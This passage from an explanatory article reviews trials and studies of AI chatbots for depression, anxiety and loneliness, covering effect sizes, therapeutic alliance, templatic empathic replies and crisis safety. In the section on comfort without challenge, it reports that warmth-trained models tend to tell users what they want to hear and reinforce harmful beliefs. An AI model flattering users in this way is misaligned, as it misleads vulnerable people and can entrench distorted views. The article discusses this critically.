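| ChatGPT | No treatment | 2.5 | 1.4, possibly chance | 40% of users after three weeks |

Kuta and colleagues put the smallest difference that matters to patients at about 3.3 points for depression and 3.7 for anxiety. By that standard, only Therabot's effect on depression was clearly worthwhile for the average user, though some people will have gained much more. ChatMind and ChatGPT did about equally well, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Its missing data are also a problem, because people who liked AI were more likely to complete the final survey. One table in the paper gives even higher dropout rates,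 of 44% to 66%.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis from November 2026, found less depression among chatbot users than in comparison groups across ten studies (d = 0.40). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot user would be less depressed than a randomly chosen person from a comparison group about 61% of the time. Eight studies showed practically no effect on anxiety (d = 0.03), which conflicts with the Therabot and Kai results. Differences between chatbots may explain this. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) notes that trials vary widely in how the chatbot structures a conversation and how long people use it.

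Improved symptoms don't necessarily mean a chatbot has met a need for empathy. Limbic's *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* reports that the company's app was as effective over six weeks as digital workbooks, which nobody thinks care about them. If the driver could feel less depressed by filling in worksheets, his recovery with a chatbot may owe more to the exercises than to the kindness. His recovery would still be a good reason to use the chatbot, but it wouldn't prove his sister wrong.

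### A bond with the helper

Psychotherapists call a good working relationship with a patient the therapeutic alliance, which includes trust, liking and agreement on goals. Users of the chatbot Therabot rated their alliance with it about as highly as a separate sample of outpatients had rated theirs with human therapists. The Therabot users had sent an average of 260 messages, and Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that they used it for about six hours on average.

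Dolan reports that Kai's users likewise rated the chatbot's warmth and professionalism as highly as other students rated those of their group therapists. This comparison was at least made within one trial, though a psychologist leading a group has less chance to bond with each student. Users who felt a stronger alliance with Kai also used it more, and those who used it more improved more. Shoshani and colleagues interpret this as the bond leading to more use, and more use leading to recovery. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are feeling better may use the app more and think more warmly of it.

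These ratings are good evidence that people can feel a bond with a machine. They are weaker evidence that AI meets deep needs, because people can give high scores within days, too soon for what is usually meant by a relationship. Beatty, Malik and colleagues, some of whom worked for Wysa, surveyed 1,205 users within five days of their installing the app for *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (2022). The average score for the bond was already 3.98 out of 5.

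The questionnaires also record only the user's experience. The driver can truthfully report that he feels appreciated whether or not anything appreciates him. That may be enough for someone who wants to feel supported, but some people want another person to care about them, and the score doesn't measure that.

### Loneliness over a month

The 28-day ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, time with other people, and emotional dependence, such as distress at being without the chatbot. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Both changes had a coefficient of 0.02 in the researchers' models, on scales several points long, so few people would notice either. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so ChatGPT may not have caused these changes.

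In a month-long study, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Heavy use could be a cause of this loneliness, a result of it, or both, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, and someone having a lonely month may well talk for longer.

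The researchers did assign the topics at random. People given personal daily prompts ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent on the chatbot than people who could talk about anything. So the trial gives little support to the fear that confiding in a chatbot makes people dependent. Participants who spoke aloud to ChatGPT did a little better than those who typed, but the advantage faded with heavier use. All these differences were small, and the high dropout described earlier makes even the randomised comparisons uncertain.

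The trial provides less evidence about companion apps, since more than 70% of participants had never used one. Fang and colleagues cite figures suggesting that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT. They also cite research on Replika users who came to feel that the chatbot had needs they had to meet, which harmed some users' mental health. Such an app could relieve more loneliness than ChatGPT does, but it could also do more harm.

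In the two-week texting trial described earlier, a stranger eased loneliness more than a chatbot did, which supports the driver's sister. But the trial was too short to show whether either kind of contact would help the driver through a winter.

### The hundredth conversation

One kind reply from an AI may work well but be a poor guide to how well a hundred would work. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, published in April 2026, shows how similar AI's replies are. The researchers sorted the content of each reply into ten "tactics", such as paraphrasing what the person said, validating feelings, giving advice or describing a similar experience. They then searched for an order of tactics that fitted as many AI replies as possible.

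The researchers found a template in one set of replies and checked it on a second. A reply may open with a short expression of feeling, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that". It then restates the problem, validates the person's feelings, and perhaps adds some encouragement, before alternating advice and information with more reassurance.

| Who wrote the replies | Replies that fit the template | How much of those replies it covers |
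| --- | --- | --- |
| Three AI models, first set | 83–90% | 85–92% |
| People with a psychology background, first set | 40% | 82% |
| Three newer AI models, second set | 60–83% | 81–91% |
| Reddit users, second set | 6% | 90% |

The second set is the fairer test because the researchers had not fitted the template to it. In that set, 69% of GPT-4o's replies matched the template.

The template is fairly loose, since it allows seven of the ten tactics, some repeatedly. It leaves out questions, offers of help and the writer's own experiences. The lack of personal experiences probably explains much of the difference from Reddit, because 68% of the Reddit replies included something about the writer's own life. A fellow driver might begin, "Mine left while I was in Rotterdam." A chatbot can't honestly write that, and the models in the first set never described experiences of their own.

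The comparison is also slightly biased against chatbots because it compares a few models with many different people, any one of whom might be just as repetitive. The driver's sister, for example, may have told him every week since March that everything happens for a reason. To find out whether a chatbot is more repetitive than a friend, researchers would have to compare a hundred of its replies to one person with a hundred of a friend's replies to the same person.

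The replies came from models that companies have since replaced, and each was a single message written without memory of the user. A chatbot that remembers a user might learn that he hates advice and stop giving it. The researchers expect people to miss the pattern at first and notice it after several conversations, but they did not test this. Kai's figures fit either outcome, since 61% of users were still active in the twelfth week and the rest may have stopped for many reasons. Some people might find a familiar order soothing, as they do with prayers.

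### Comfort without challenge

Roughly nine out of ten AI replies in both sets included validation, while between 1% and 11% of those in the first set included questions. Suppose the driver writes that his ex-wife has turned their daughter against him. A good friend might ask what the daughter actually said. An AI following the template would say how painful that must be and suggest ways to cope. Validating his hurt is reasonable, but if nobody asks about the daughter, he may take the sympathy as agreement that his ex-wife is to blame.

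The problem gets worse when a chatbot also agrees with the driver's account. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* cites 2026 research in which training models to be warmer also made them more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Other studies it cites link such agreement to more extreme and more certain opinions, and to less willingness to help others. The driver could be less inclined to ring his daughter after a comforting conversation with a chatbot.

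This may be why ratings of helpfulness can differ from real benefit. Cognitive behavioural therapy involves testing whether painful beliefs are true, which people don't always enjoy at the time. A therapy chatbot can follow instructions to do the same. Limbic, which employs Rollwage and colleagues, says that general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude can reinforce harmful beliefs and lack therapeutic structure. Limbic sells an alternative, but its criticism is consistent with the research on agreement. However, ChatGPT did about as well as a structured therapy chatbot in Kuta's trial, so excessive agreement evidently doesn't prevent all benefit.

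### When someone is in danger

A chatbot that misses a crisis could do far more harm than one that is too agreeable. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a review from July 2026, reports that leading models showed substantial gaps in safety and consistency when tested on psychiatric tasks, particularly tasks that ran over several turns. The tasks covered clinical work in general, so this finding doesn't show how often a chatbot overlooks someone who is suicidal.

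Most systems will probably respond with a crisis line if the driver writes that he wants to die. They may be more likely to miss warning signs spread across several messages. For example, he might mention on Monday that he has given his dog to his brother, and on Thursday thank the chatbot for everything. Neither message is alarming alone, but a friend who knew how much he loved the dog would be worried by Thursday.

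In the Therabot trial, staff read every reply after the chatbot had sent it. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Participants sent roughly 27,600 messages, so staff made about one correction for every 2,100 messages. The rate per message is low, but as many as one user in eight could have received a reply that needed correcting. Someone using a chatbot alone has no clinician to call them the next day and correct the mistake.

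ReachMD reports no serious adverse events in the Kai trial, and four of its 336 users had a brief increase in distress, about the same as in group therapy. This is reassuring about common harms, but the trial was too small to rule out rare ones. With no serious harms among 336 people, a standard statistical rule puts the highest plausible rate at about 3 ÷ 336, or 0.9%. The true rate may be far lower, but 0.9% of a million users would be about 9,000 people. The trial also recruited students with mild to moderate distress and had humans on call, so its conditions were safer than those in which many people use chatbots.

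### The human help people can actually get

Human help also has serious failings, and one is that few people get it. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that 23% of people with depression in high-income countries receive even minimally adequate treatment, and 8% in poorer ones. Average waits for mental health services exceed three months. The United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider, according to Dartmouth.

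People who do get help may not get good help. The Israeli students in group therapy with licensed psychologists were no less anxious afterwards than students on the waiting list. People also hold back from each other out of shame or fear of judgement, which is partly why some confide in a chatbot. The driver may never have told his sister that he cries in lay-bys, in which case she has had little chance to comfort him.

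The case for a chatbot is fairly strong for someone with no therapist and nobody to call. The trials found that chatbots reduced depression, usually modestly, compared with waiting or doing nothing, and they would give up very little by trying one. It would be wrong to dismiss the relief because a machine provided it.

The case for AI support is weaker for someone who has close relationships and might drift away from them. Kai's users became less likely to say that they intended to seek therapy. They may no longer have needed it, or the app may have helped just enough that they put it off. People who confided in ChatGPT for a month also became more willing to choose an AI for personal matters, as described earlier. Neither result shows that anyone lost a friend, but the studies lasted only weeks, which is too short for a friendship to lapse.

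No trial has measured what a long friendship or years of therapy provide. The Kai trial followed students for about six months, longer than the other trials described here. Memory is part of what chatbots lack. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* notes that poor continuity and a weak memory for context reduce people's trust in a chatbot and their long-term use of it. Better software can fix much of that, and a chatbot may soon remember details such as the date of a user's divorce more reliably than a close relative does.

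Remembering the date is only part of being known. His sister was at the wedding, has been wrong about him and apologised, and would have to rearrange her week to visit him. If empathy matters partly as a sign of who will turn up, as Perry argues, a questionnaire after 12 weeks could not measure it. Researchers would have to follow people for years and count who came when something went wrong. They would also have to find out whether people like the driver still answered their sisters' calls after talking things through with a chatbot.
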